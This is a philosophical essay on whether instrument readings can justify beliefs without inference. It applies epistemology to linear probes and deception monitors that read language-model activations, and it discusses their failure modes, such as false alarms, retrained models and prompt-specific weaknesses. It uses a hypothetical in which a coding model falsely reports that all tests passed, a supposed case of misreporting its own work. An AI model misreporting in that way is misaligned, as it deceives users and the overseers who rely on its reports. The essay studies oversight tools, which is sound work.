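# Can instrument readings justify beliefs about a system's internal states without inference?

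## What would it mean for a reading to justify a belief without inference?

Philosophers have long asked whether every reasonable belief needs support from other beliefs. Many think that seeing a cup on a table is enough to justify believing it is there. But a doctor who concludes from a blood test that a patient has an infection also relies on a good deal of knowledge about blood and the test.

Instrument readings resemble both of these cases. An experienced cook glances at an oven thermometer and immediately believes that the oven is too hot, with no more reasoning than it takes to see a cup. But a thermometer can stick, and a cook who didn't know what the dial was for would learn nothing about the oven by looking at it.

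This question now has some practical importance because researchers build instruments that take numbers from inside AI systems. They use those numbers to claim that a language model (a program that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) knows some fact, suspects that someone is testing it, or is deceiving the person it is writing to. Here, a *reading* is whatever an instrument displays or returns, such as a number, an alarm, a label or a sentence. An *internal state* is a condition inside a system that helps explain what the system does. Can a reading justify a belief about an internal state on its own, as seeing a cup seems to justify believing that the cup is there, or does the justification always depend on further beliefs about the instrument?

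### Justification and what it rests on

To have justification for a belief is to have good reason to hold it, and that reason can fall well short of proof. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, a paper on whether the senses can justify beliefs about the world, concedes that what people learn by looking is always open to correction. Information that removes or weakens a justification is a *defeater*. Pryor lists several kinds for perception, and each has a rough counterpart for a fuel gauge. A driver whose gauge points to empty might remember filling the tank an hour ago, which is evidence that the tank is not empty. He might be parked on a slope too steep for any float gauge to give the level. He might know that the wiring is faulty, or learn that a mechanic has disconnected the sensor, which would explain the needle's position whatever is in the tank. Pryor holds that when there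 is no such information, this defeasible kind of justification is all a person needs.

A person can have good reason to believe something without believing it for that reason. A juror may have heard excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty, yet believe he is guilty only because she dislikes his face. Philosophers often say that she has *propositional* justification, because she has good reason to believe he is guilty, but lacks *doxastic* justification, because her belief isn't based on that reason. Pryor calls a belief that is based on good reasons "well-founded", but he limits his discussion to the reasons a person has.

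Pryor defines two kinds of justification by where they come from. A person is *mediately* justified in believing something if the justification rests in part on justification for believing other, supporting propositions. She is *immediately* justified if it doesn't rest on evidence or justification for believing anything else. Immediate justification need not be strong. His example is a person's beliefs about why she did something. She ordinarily doesn't work out her motive from evidence, but she can be wrong about which of two motives moved her.

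This account depends mostly on the phrase "rests on", which Pryor explains through a murder case. Suppose a detective's reasons for accusing the butler depend on the assumption that the murderer was left-handed. The detective cannot then defend that assumption by pointing out that the butler is left-handed and did it. He needs a reason to think the murderer was left-handed that does not already assume the butler's guilt. When one belief needs another in this way, the supporting belief must be justified independently of the belief it supports. This requirement concerns the order of reasons, regardless of which belief anyone thought of first.

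### The gas gauge

Pryor's main example is a driver who looks at his gas gauge, which appears to read "E". For no good reason, the driver suspects that he is hallucinating the gauge. So he does not come to believe that the gauge reads "E" or that he is out of gas.

The driver's suspicion is groundless, so it doesn't affect the reasons he had before it occurred to him. He has justification for believing that he is out of gas, even though he does not believe it. That justification depends on his justification for believing that the gauge reads "E". If he had no reason to think the needle is on "E", the gauge would give him no reason to think the tank is empty. One proposition therefore supports the other, although he believes neither and has done no reasoning.

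Without the odd suspicion, the driver glances down and simply believes that he is out of gas, with no intermediate thought about needles. Pryor holds that the driver's justification is still mediate, because what he has reason to believe about the tank depends on what he has reason to believe about the gauge. Later in the paper, Pryor adds that the justification also draws on background knowledge about cars and gas gauges. He contrasts this with seeing a light ahead and believing that there is one, where in his view the experience alone justifies the belief. Philosophers of perception dispute the claim about the light, but the point about the gauge does not depend on it. Pryor notes that even a moderate coherentist, who thinks that no belief is absolutely basic, can agree that reasons about the gauge come before reasons about the tank.

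"Non-inferential" has two senses. In the psychological sense, a belief is non-inferential, or *uninferred*, if the person formed it without reasoning. In the other sense, a justification is non-inferential, or *immediate*, if it rests on no other justification. The driver's belief about his tank is uninferred, but his justification for it is mediate. The speed and ease with which experts read their instruments therefore do little to settle whether their justification is immediate. A radiologist who sees a fracture in half a second has an uninferred belief, but her justification for it may still rest on other justifications. Pryor also allows one belief to have both kinds of support, so a person can reason her way to a conclusion for which she also has immediate justification.

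Given the restriction noted above, Pryor's example shows only what the driver has *reason* to believe. It does not show that a driver who jumps straight to "out of gas" holds a well-founded belief. Malmgren (2018), in *Varieties of Inference?*, uses "inferential" and "non-inferential" for Pryor's mediate and immediate. On what she takes to be the standard view, a belief is inferentially justified only if the believer is justified in believing the premises and bases her belief in the conclusion on her belief in them. The believer's beliefs in the premises must partly explain why she believes the conclusion, but she need not have rehearsed an argument.

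Malmgren then describes people who do not seem to fit the usual sharp division. One of them, Peggy, hears her field assistant call out the markings and wingspan of a bird overhead and immediately judges what species it was. She does not deliberate, and if asked afterwards she could give at most a fragment of her grounds. Her judgement looks reasonable. It seems to depend on what she knows about birds, which is a reason to call it inferentially justified, but it is at best unclear that she has a justified belief in every premise a decent argument for it would need. Malmgren concludes that the division cannot be right as it stands. People who read the same instrument every day may well be in Peggy's position.

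### From activations to a number on a screen

The AI systems at issue are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn 2026) gives the simple example of a network that sorts pictures into cats and non-cats. Each 28-by-28-pixel picture goes in as a list of 784 numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The last layer produces a label. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the labels are mostly right on examples whose answers are already known, without anyone writing a rule for what a cat looks like.

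A network's *activations* are the numbers its intermediate layers compute while processing an input. A language model's input is text split into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and each token has its own list of activations at every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the standard design these lists are running totals. Each component of a layer reads the current list and adds its contribution, so the list at a given depth is the sum of the initial encoding of the text and everything added since.

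A person who looked at such a list would see only a long column of decimals. To get something usable out of it, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. They collect texts that they have already labelled, say as deceptive or honest, run each text through the model, and save the activations at some chosen layer. Then they look for a set of weights that gives the deceptive texts high scores and the honest ones low scores. For a linear probe, the simplest and most studied kind, the score is

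score = w·x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means that one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. *Beyond Liars' Bench*, a comparison of deception probes, writes the last step as P(y = 1 | h) = σ(wᵀh + b), with h for the activations (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026). The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1: a score of zero becomes 0.5, large positive scores approach 1 and large negative ones approach 0.

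For example, let three activations be x = (2.0, −1.0, 1.2), with w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and b = −0.95. The products are 1.6, 0.5 and 1.44, which add up to 3.54. Adding the constant b gives a score of 2.59, and σ(2.59) is about 0.93. Real probes do the same with much longer lists, and they also need a rule for handling texts of many tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes that average w·x over all the tokens, while other researchers read a single token near the end.

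A cruder way to get the weights is to subtract the average activations of the honest examples from the average of the deceptive ones. The same method can be used for quite different properties. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses it for four of its ten probes, which score whether a model's activations resemble those produced by test prompts or by ordinary use. The arithmetic is the same for every property, so a probe's label, such as "deception", comes from the examples its makers chose and how they labelled them.

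A *monitor* is an instrument that runs while a system is in use and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, developed probes of this sort to catch users who want help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in its Gemini models. The attraction is price. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost, whereas having a second language model read every conversation could double it. (Some newer instruments, automated readers, return a sentence about the activations instead of a number.)

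### Indications and outcomes

Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, distinguishes an instrument's *indications* from measurement *outcomes*. An indication is the final state of the instrument after a run, such as the position of a pointer or the digits on a display. An outcome is a claim to know something about the object being measured, typically of the form "quantity Q associated with object O has value q with uncertainty U". With a fuel gauge, the needle's position on "E" is an indication, and the claim that the tank holds less than four litres, give or take one, is an outcome.

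Getting from an indication to an outcome takes, in Tal's words, "a chain of inferences", and these inferences depend on how people model the instrument, the object and the surroundings. A central part of this modelling is the calibration function, which relates possible values of the quantity to possible indications and to outside influences, such as the slope under the car. Someone who models the same instrument differently may get a different outcome from the same indication.

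It is especially easy to read too much into numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Similarly, a transcript with a probe score of 0.93 is not necessarily twice as deceptive as one with a score of 0.465. The score also doesn't imply that 93 in 100 such transcripts are deceptive, since that proportion depends partly on how common deception is.

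Tal's account does not rule out justification without inference, because it leaves open who has to do the inferring. Engineers at the car factory worked out how needle positions correspond to fuel levels, and the driver relies on their result without ever having heard of them. The question about justification is still whether he needs some reason to think they did it properly, and a description of their work does not answer it.

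### A reading of 0.93

In a hypothetical case, a company uses a language model to write software, and a deception monitor built from a linear probe scores the transcript of each session. In one session, the model tells a user that it has run all the tests and that they passed. The monitor shows 0.93, the alarm goes off, and an analyst looks at the screen. She could now form at least three beliefs.

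One of her beliefs, the *display belief*, is that the display shows 0.93. She forms it by looking at a screen in good light. If perception justifies any belief immediately, this belief, or one very close to it, is a good candidate.

Another is that the model's activations had a certain pattern, the *activation belief*. Here the monitor has to be working properly, which means the software must be reading the right layer of the right model and the number must belong to this transcript, not the last one. If so, the link between the display and the activations is arithmetic, but many quite different sets of activations can produce the same number. In the toy case above, the activations (2.5, −0.2, 1.2) would have produced the same 0.93 as (2.0, −1.0, 1.2), because the two changes cancel out in the sum. The analyst can therefore believe only that the activations lie a certain distance along the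 direction given by the probe's weights.

The last is that the model is deceiving the user, the *deception belief*. It goes far beyond the arithmetic. According to Barez and colleagues, success with a probe is evidence that the activations contain information about a property, but does not establish whether the model uses that information. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They avoid the word "deceiving" when they define this target because deception usually involves an intention.

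Even for this modest target, they must decide what a model believes, and they accept any of three kinds of evidence that it believes a fact. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the fact, such as a tool's output. The model may assert the fact once the experimenters remove a pressure to deny it. Or the model may have needed to learn the fact to do well in training. In the invented session, a test log showing two failures, a few lines above the model's cheerful summary, would be evidence of the first kind. If the monitor's makers had labelled their examples this way, a high score would most directly support the claim that the model said something it had clear evidence against. It would take a further step to conclude that the model *meant* to mislead the user.

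In practice, people tend to report all three beliefs in one sentence, "the monitor detected deception". The deception belief then seems secure because the display belief is, though nobody has argued for it. The question of whether readings justify beliefs about internal states is about the deception belief. The display belief is about a screen. The activation belief is about the inside of the system, but only about a position along a line in a space of numbers. Somebody would still have to show that this position is a condition that helps explain why the model wrote what it wrote.

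Malmgren offers a rough test for whether one belief depends on another in the way inference requires, which is to ask whether the person would lose the first if she lost the second, and whether the reverse also holds. If the analyst lost her reason to think that the display shows 0.93 (a colleague admits to having pasted a fake screenshot over it), she would lose her reason to think that the model is deceiving anyone. If instead she learned that the model had been honest, she would still have her reason to think that the display shows 0.93. The dependence runs one way, which suggests that the deception belief is at least partly mediate. Malmgren treats the test as fallible, partly because a one-way dependence can also arise when something merely *enables* a belief without being part of its justification. Pryor similarly allows that a person may need background beliefs to have the concepts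 a thought involves, and that this need does not by itself make the thought's justification rest on those beliefs. The analyst has to know what "deception" means, and much of the disagreement depends on whether her knowledge that high scores tend to go with deception belongs with her grasp of the word or with her reasons.

### The possible answers

Some philosophers would say that a reading can justify a belief without inference if the instrument is reliable, meaning that it tends to yield true beliefs where people use it. Pryor mentions that certain externalists, who think a belief can be justified by something the believer is unaware of, take this view of the senses. They hold that perceptual beliefs only have to be reliable to be justified, and that the perceiver needs no evidence that they are reliable. On this view, the analyst's belief is justified if high monitor scores do in fact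 go with deception in transcripts like this one, whether or not she knows that they do.

Others would say that a reading justifies the deception belief only for someone with reason to trust the instrument. As with the gas gauge, the analyst may form her belief at a glance, without thinking about how the monitor was tested. But she must have justification for believing that its scores are informative, and that justification must not depend on the current reading. Her justification for the deception belief would therefore be mediate, even though she did not infer the belief.

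On the strictest view, a reading never justifies a belief about a hidden state without inference. It supports the belief only as a premise, so the analyst has to hold the deception belief *because* she holds beliefs about the display and the instrument. Malmgren's standard conception suggests this view if one reads its condition on basing in the strongest sense. Some coherentists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, because they think even the belief that one has hands gets its support partly from the belief that one's senses are not deceiving one.

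The answers differ when two people look at the same reading. Suppose the monitor is very reliable, and an analyst and a visitor both see a panel headed "deception", a figure of 0.93 and a red light. Both come to believe that the model is deceiving someone. The analyst has read the results of the monitor's trials, while the visitor has no grounds for an opinion about the monitor. If reliability is enough, his belief is as well justified as hers. If one needs reason to trust the instrument, only her belief is justified, however often beliefs like his turn out true. If a reading can never justify a belief without inference, even her belief is unjustified if she formed it from the red light alone, without relying on what she had read about the trials.

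## Is a reliable instrument enough?

The visitor who believes the red light, knowing nothing about the monitor behind it, has his best defenders among the reliabilists, as philosophers call those who tie justification to reliability. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, a survey of the view and its competitors, credits Alvin Goldman with its most developed version, *process reliabilism*. With the clause that Goldman added to deal with defeaters, it comes to this:

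A belief is justified if and only if (i) a reliable process produced it and (ii) nothing defeats it.

A process is reliable if a high proportion of the beliefs it produces across some relevant range of situations are true. Goldman declined to say how high, since the ordinary word "justified" is about as vague as "tall". He argued from examples. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs, and many of those beliefs are false. Perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs, which are mostly true.

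Neither clause requires the believer to have an opinion about the process, so the visitor satisfies both as long as he has no information that counts against the alarm. Reading about the trials gives the analyst a second justified belief, that the monitor is reliable.

In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), D. M. Armstrong proposed that a person who knows something without inference stands to the fact as a good thermometer stands to the temperature. A stuck thermometer can show the right figure by luck, but a good one shows it because, given its construction and surroundings, it would not show that figure at any other temperature. Armstrong wanted the same lawlike connection between a person's belief and the fact. On his picture, the visitor is like a second instrument connected to the monitor. If the monitor responds only to deception and the visitor responds only to the monitor, then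 the visitor responds only to deception.

Armstrong's proposal is about knowledge, while Goldman's condition is about justification, and the difference matters for false alarms. If a monitor wrongly indicates that a model is deceiving a user, nobody can know that the model is deceiving the user, because it isn't. But believing it could still be justified if the monitor is generally reliable.

### The thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head

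In 1980, Laurence BonJour described a clairvoyant named Norman, whose hunches always turn out to be true. Norman has never checked them and has no evidence for or against having this power. One day he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. A reliable process produced the belief, yet BonJour thinks it is plainly unjustified. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to, so that belief cannot support anything else. If he doesn't believe it, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to give up the belief that the president is in New York.

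Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is closer to the present subject because his hidden faculty is an instrument. Nagel (2012) quotes the case in full in *Knowledge and Reliability*. Without telling Truetemp, a surgeon implants in him a very accurate thermometer and a small computer that makes him think of whatever temperature the thermometer records. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts without reflection and never checks them. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is, but Lehrer says he surely doesn't know it.

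The visitor resembles Truetemp, except that his instrument is on the wall instead of his scalp. He does have one advantage, because the panel has a label and he knows that people usually label panels correctly. Suppose instead that "0.93" on an unmarked screen made him believe, for no reason he could name, that some model was deceiving someone. He would then seem to have no advantage over Truetemp.

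Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman has a defeater after all. Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now, because odd beliefs would keep occurring to him and ordinary checks would confirm them. Beddor finds this attractive and extends it to Truetemp, who has every reason to think he is an ordinary man who cannot feel the temperature to the degree. To test the idea, Beddor imagines a baby Norman, too young to have gathered any such evidence, who believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. Beddor is inclined to call the baby's belief justified, though he grants that others will feel that something is still wrong with it.

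If Goldman is right, the visitor needs no evidence that the monitor is reliable, as long as he has none against it. But adults usually have some reason for doubt. He may have read that polygraphs mistake nervous people for liars, or he may doubt that anyone can detect a lie from a column of decimals. Either could defeat his justification, even if this monitor is excellent.

Goldman explained the negative verdict on Truetemp by saying that people compare each case with familiar examples of good and bad belief formation, and that Truetemp matches none of the good ones. Nagel objects that a failure to match should leave people with no verdict. Nagel also thinks Goldman concedes too much by granting that Truetemp's belief is reliably formed.

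In Nagel's account, the implant only makes Truetemp think *of* 104 degrees. He comes to believe that it is 104 degrees, or at least to endorse it, when he accepts the thought. People constantly check where their thoughts come from, usually automatically, by how vivid a thought is and how easily it comes. When a thought is peculiar or the stakes are high, they check deliberately, and a deliberate check is only as good as the information they can consciously bring to it. Truetemp has no such information and accepts the thought anyway. Nagel argues that this is an unreliable way to form beliefs, even though these particular thoughts are true, and that the case therefore doesn't show that a reliably formed belief can be unjustified.

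Lehrer's defenders can reply that in his story the implant also causes the acceptance, and only of accurate thoughts about temperature, which would make the whole process reliable. Nagel allows that one can read the case this way with some effort. She thinks people then misjudge it because they find it hard to imagine someone forming beliefs so unselfconsciously. Her explanation defends reliabilism against the example but gives no reason to accept the theory.

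However, her account still gives reasons a role when an analyst uses the monitor. An analyst who clears fifty alarms a day may well form her beliefs automatically. But before she accuses a model of deceiving a customer, she will probably stop and ask whether the alarm is right, and her reliability then depends on what she can recall. She can recall the trial results, but the visitor has no evidence to consider. So even someone who cares only about reliability has grounds to want people who deliberate about a reading to have reasons for trusting it.

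### Adding evidence to reliability

Some reliabilists have tried to handle the Norman case by including evidence in their theory. Juan Comesaña, whom Beddor discusses first, proposed that a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process *based on evidence the person has*. Norman's belief pops into his head, so it doesn't meet this condition. Beddor then asks what would happen if each of Norman's hunches came with a distinctive ringing in his ears. The ringing seems to be evidence, and if evidence supports whatever it objectively makes probable, the ringing is excellent evidence about the president.

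A similar case led Comesaña to change his mind about support. A trainee doctor who has not studied sees a pattern of symptoms that only one disease can cause. Objectively, the symptoms make the disease all but certain, but the trainee does not know of the connection, and it seems wrong to say that they support his believing in the disease. Someone who sees an unlabelled 0.93 without having learned what the monitor does is in the same position. Comesaña now explains support by a notion of evidential probability that he does not reduce to how often beliefs are true. Beddor thinks this gives up one of the main attractions of reliabilism, that it explains justification without terms such as "evidence" that themselves need explaining.

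One of Beddor's own proposals, Reasons Reliabilism, is meant to keep that attraction by defining reasons in terms of reliable processes. A person has a basic reason to believe something if she is in a state other than belief, such as a visual experience, and a reliable process available to her would lead from that state to believing it. She has a non-basic reason if the process starts from something else she has reason to believe and is *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it usually gives true results when it starts from truths.

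This definition has an odd result for the analyst. If she can reach the deception belief only through a belief about what the display shows, her reason for it is non-basic. But if a year of practice has given her a reliable process that goes straight from seeing the panel to the deception belief, she has a basic reason, one that depends on no other belief. So training could turn mediate justification into immediate justification, even though Pryor's gas gauge example suggested that how easily someone reads an instrument doesn't affect which kind of justification they have. A reliabilist may accept the result. Anyone persuaded by the trainee doctor example will ask why repetition should give the analyst a new kind of reason when the connection between scores and deception hasn't changed.

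Beddor's proposal handles defeat better than Goldman's. Goldman said that a belief is defeated if the person could also have used another reliable process that would have led her to give it up. Suppose a usually trustworthy colleague tells the analyst that the monitor has been reading the wrong layer, and then the engineer in charge tells her that the colleague is thinking of a different monitor. The analyst's justification seems to return. But believing the colleague is still a reliable process that she could use, so Goldman's definition implies that her belief remains defeated.

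Beddor borrows a remedy from John Pollock, who worked out the status of competing reasons in stages. At stage 0, every reason counts. At each later stage, a reason counts unless it is defeated by one that counted at the stage before. At stage 1, the colleague's remark defeats the reading, and the engineer's correction defeats the remark. Because the remark did not count at stage 1, the reading counts again at stage 2 and at every later stage. A reason is ultimately undefeated if it counts at every stage from some stage onward.

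### Sellars's demand

Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), asked for more than any of these theories. For someone's report "This is green" to express knowledge, it must be a reliable sign that something green is present, and she must also *know* that such reports are reliable signs in the conditions she is in. In his view, she does not infer the colour from this knowledge, but the authority of her report depends on other things she knows. The visitor meets only the first condition, while the analyst may meet both.

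One objection is that people could learn that their reports are reliable only from observations that already counted as knowledge. Sellars answered that a person can now know that her earlier responses were reliable, even though they weren't knowledge when she made them. A second objection is that small children seem to know what they see without knowing anything about the conditions for seeing it well. This is a serious objection to what Sellars says about colours, but it is much weaker when applied to deception monitors, because nobody learns to read those as a small child.

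Weiner (2005), in *Why Does Justification Matter?*, defends a milder requirement for justification: a person must have reached her belief by a method that she *would be* justified in believing reliable, whether or not she has considered its reliability. He describes two people with the same experiences, each looking at a clock that reads six, though one clock works and the other has stopped. Reliabilists credit only the person with the working clock with what Weiner calls warrant, but on his view both people can be equally justified. Likewise, two analysts who had read the same trial results and saw the same 0.93 could be equally justified, even if one analyst's monitor had broken overnight without any visible sign.

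A reliabilist can say that the analyst with the broken monitor is blameless but unjustified. Beddor illustrates this reply with a driver whose speedometer has just failed and shows 59 when he is doing 61 in a 60 zone. He breaks the limit but has an excellent excuse. Beddor doubts that calling such beliefs excusable is enough, because it is unclear what else a person in that position ought to believe.

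William Alston held that believing something on bad grounds is a poor way to seek the truth, even if the person is blameless. Weiner thinks this argument also undermines the special importance of reliability, because if all that matters is reaching the truth, a true belief is better than a reliably formed one. People can use only the information they have when deciding what to believe, and the two analysts have the same information.

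### Brandom's potsherd expert

Robert Brandom, in *Articulating Reasons* (2000), agrees with the reliabilists about some individual cases. He describes an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking, reliably though not infallibly. She cannot say what features she goes by, and she distrusts these impressions so much that she never reports a classification before doing microscopic and chemical tests. Colleagues who have followed her work for years have noticed that her first impressions are usually right. When the tests confirm a first impression that a fragment is Toltec, it seems reasonable for them to say that she knew it all along. If so, she had knowledge she could not have justified.

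Her distrust is essential to the example. If she came to agree with her colleagues that she has a reliable eye, she could argue, "I am inclined to call this Toltec, my inclinations about such fragments are usually right, so it is probably Toltec." This is a decent inference, even though she still has no idea how she identifies the fragments. Brandom gives a similar example of chicken-sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females. As he heard the story, they think they do it by sight but actually use smell. They too could cite their success as a reason, despite being wrong about its source. Anyone who believes she is reliable therefore has an inferential justification available, so only people who are reliable but don't believe they are can have knowledge without reasons.

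Their colleagues also rely on inference. Calling the expert reliable means being willing to reason from "she thinks it is Toltec" to "it is Toltec". In Brandom's view, treating someone as reliable is a way of treating her belief as a reason, so reliability does not replace reasons.

Brandom then argues that not *all* knowledge could be like the expert's. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things, and iron reliably responds to damp by rusting, but neither believes anything. Believing that something is red requires some grasp of what follows from its being red and what would count against it. If nobody in a community gave or asked for reasons, its members would respond reliably to things but have no beliefs that reliability could turn into knowledge. This is also his answer to Armstrong's thermometer, which responds to the temperature without understanding anything about it.

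The argument is persuasive against the view that reliability is all that matters, but it rules out less about individual readers of instruments than it may seem to. The visitor is a single exception among people who can give reasons, so Brandom can allow that he *knows* the model is deceiving someone, even without justification, provided that the monitor is good enough. Brandom shows that the analyst has an inferential justification available, but she may also have a non-inferential one, since, as Pryor pointed out, the same belief can have both kinds of support. To show that her justification is *only* inferential, one would have to argue that the reading gives her no justification without her opinion of the monitor, as Sellars thought.

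### Dretske's voltmeter

Fred Dretske thought that an instrument could give people knowledge even if they had never considered whether it worked. Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, a summary of his book of the same name, describes knowledge as belief that information produces. His definition of information, which The Informational Turn, a philosophy blog, sets out, is strict. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

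P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. In other words, the signal settles something that was open before. The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information* illustrates the definition with a clock whose battery died at 6:30 one evening. Someone who happens to look at it at 6:30 the next evening forms a true belief, but the clock would have shown 6:30 at any time, so the probability that it is right is 1 in 1,440.

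No real instrument seems to pass this test, since any of them could be faulty. Dretske's book addresses the problem with the example of a voltmeter. The pointer's position depends on the voltage across the terminals, but also on the resistance of the leads, the strength of a magnet and the stiffness of a spring. In an ordinary meter, only the voltage is really free to vary, so the pointer gives information about the voltage. Dretske calls the fixed background the *channel conditions*. The signal depends on them, but they either have no genuine alternatives or give the receiver no new information, for instance because he has just checked them.

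Someone reading an instrument may take these conditions for granted. On Dretske's view, as Jaeger (2004) explains it, a person can see that there is beer in the fridge without further information that the way things look to her is reliable. Merely imagining that the spring could go slack is not enough to undermine a reading. Goldman (1976) similarly proposed that a person who knows something can tell it apart from the relevant alternatives, which need not include every logical possibility.

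If someone drops the meter, or if the maker used springs of a kind that goes slack, several voltages could produce the same pointer position, so the reading no longer establishes which one is present. The user can test the meter by connecting it to a battery of known voltage. Because the voltage is already known, the pointer position then gives information about the meter. A single reading cannot both test the meter and measure an unknown voltage.

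Some of the background conditions the analyst relies on are as stable as a good spring. If the software has been reading the right layer all month and nobody has touched it, the 0.93 carries information about where the model's activations lie along the probe's direction. But companies retrain and replace language models far more often than springs wear out, and a new version may represent things differently. If the model changes without the analyst's knowledge, the probe may no longer work on it, and she could keep reading the screen with complete confidence while learning nothing from it.

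The belief that the model is deceiving the user has to meet a stricter test. Under Dretske's definition, the alarm carries that information only if no honest transcript could have set it off in the circumstances. A monitor that sometimes raises false alarms on transcripts like this one does not meet that test.

In *Probability and information*, a commentary published with Dretske's summary, Suppes thinks that requiring a probability of 1 is a mistake, but one that need not defeat the general plan. Relaxing the requirement, however, makes it harder to preserve information along a chain, as Dretske wanted, such as from the activations to the score and from the score to the screen. If each of three independent links holds with a probability of 0.95, all three hold with a probability of only about 0.86, so the probability for a whole chain can fall below whatever threshold one picks, even when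 each link meets it.

*Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* raises a different objection, that there seems to be no way to tighten Dretske's account without bringing back some theory of justification. The voltmeter example gives this objection some support. Dretske can say when the background is fixed, but the analyst also wants to know when she is entitled to treat it as fixed. She may have excellent reasons to trust a monitor whose background has just shifted.

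### Which process produced the belief?

All the reliabilist verdicts so far have assumed that the analyst's process has a definite degree of reliability. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that it doesn't, an objection known as the *generality problem*. In Beddor's version, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny Tuesday and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near her house. Her process can be correctly described as perception, as vision, as vision in good light, or as vision on a Tuesday while wearing clean shoes. Reliability belongs to types of process, and these types may differ in reliability, so someone has to say which type counts.

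How we describe the analyst's method can change whether the 0.93 reading justifies her belief. Suppose, for illustration, that the probe's alarms are right 90 per cent of the time over all the models the company uses, 97 per cent of the time on the model that wrote this session, and only 55 per cent of the time on prompts like this one, which ask a model to run software tests and report the results. The analyst trusted this probe, trusted it on this model, and trusted it on prompts like this one, so all three descriptions are accurate. Her belief looks well justified on the first two and little better than a coin toss on the third. Insisting on the narrowest description doesn't help. Trusting this probe on exactly this transcript is always right if the model is deceiving the user and always wrong if it isn't, so calling that method reliable would only mean that her belief is true.

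One response is to go by how people ordinarily describe the way someone formed a belief. Beddor reports experiments in which Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. For twelve of the sixteen prompts, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. People's ratings of how reliable the process was also correlated closely with other people's ratings of how justified the belief was. Most people would probably say that the analyst "read it off the monitor", which favours the broadest of the three descriptions. Her engineers would very likely give a narrower description, and it is not obvious why ordinary usage should take precedence over theirs.

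Jack Lyons draws on cognitive science instead. He classifies a belief-forming process by the mental algorithm that carries it out and the psychological factors that affect it, such as attention. This works quite well for Smith, but the analyst's probe is outside her head. She could use the same mental algorithm when glancing at a good monitor and a useless one, and Lyons's method by itself would put both resulting beliefs in one class.

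Comesaña suggested that the relevant type of process is always "believing this on the basis of that evidence". Beddor replies that the evidence can be described in as many ways as the process. The analyst's evidence can be described as a high score, a high score from this probe, or a high score from this probe on a report about software tests. Beddor concludes that evidentialists have the problem too. Anyone who says that the juror in the earlier example based her belief in the defendant's guilt on a bad reason needs some way to say what that reason was.

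Brandom uses Goldman's example of a driver who sees a real barn in a county full of barn façades to argue that objective probabilities alone cannot determine whether the driver knows he is seeing a barn. The driver seems unreliable in that county. But the county might lie in a state where nearly all the barns are real, and the state in a country where nearly all are fake. He would then be reliable relative to the state but unreliable relative to the country. Zalabardo (2017) replies in *Inferentialism and knowledge* that this problem does not undermine an account on which non-inferential knowledge consists in tracking the truth, if the account defines tracking by conditional probabilities.

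The trial reports are some help to the analyst whichever side is right. She may learn from them which models and sorts of prompt the testers tried. If the testers never tried reports about software tests, she has a reason to hesitate over this 0.93, and the visitor could not have found that reason by looking at the screen.

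## How does reading an instrument differ from perceiving?

People don't ask for test results before trusting their own eyes. But if the analyst needs reasons to trust her monitor before she can justifiably believe its alarm, she might also need reasons to trust her vision before she can justifiably believe that there is a cup on her desk. She could hardly get those reasons without using her senses, and sceptics conclude that such beliefs are never justified. Anyone who rejects that conclusion but still requires the analyst to have reasons to trust her monitor has to explain why the same requirement doesn't apply to her eyes.

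### Dogmatism

According to Pryor, when it perceptually seems to someone that p, she thereby has immediate justification for believing p. She needs no reason to think that her senses are reliable or that no demon is deceiving her. Pryor calls this view *dogmatism* and takes the idea from G. E. Moore, who claimed to know that he had hands although he couldn't prove it to a sceptic.

Pryor thinks that having an experience is enough to justify a perceiver's belief. She doesn't need to notice the experience or use it as a premise. Similarly, someone who justifiably believes that it is cold and raining is thereby justified in believing that it is raining, without having to observe that she holds the first belief.

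In his positive argument, Pryor observes that someone asked what justifies her in believing that there are hands in front of her is likely to answer that she can simply see them. She might be wrong, but her answer doesn't seem to leave out a premise about her eyesight. Pryor proposes to keep this natural view until an objection forces him to give it up, and he argues that the familiar objections apply only to stronger claims than his. For example, the fact that people sometimes misperceive things shows only that perceptual justification can be defeated, which he accepts.

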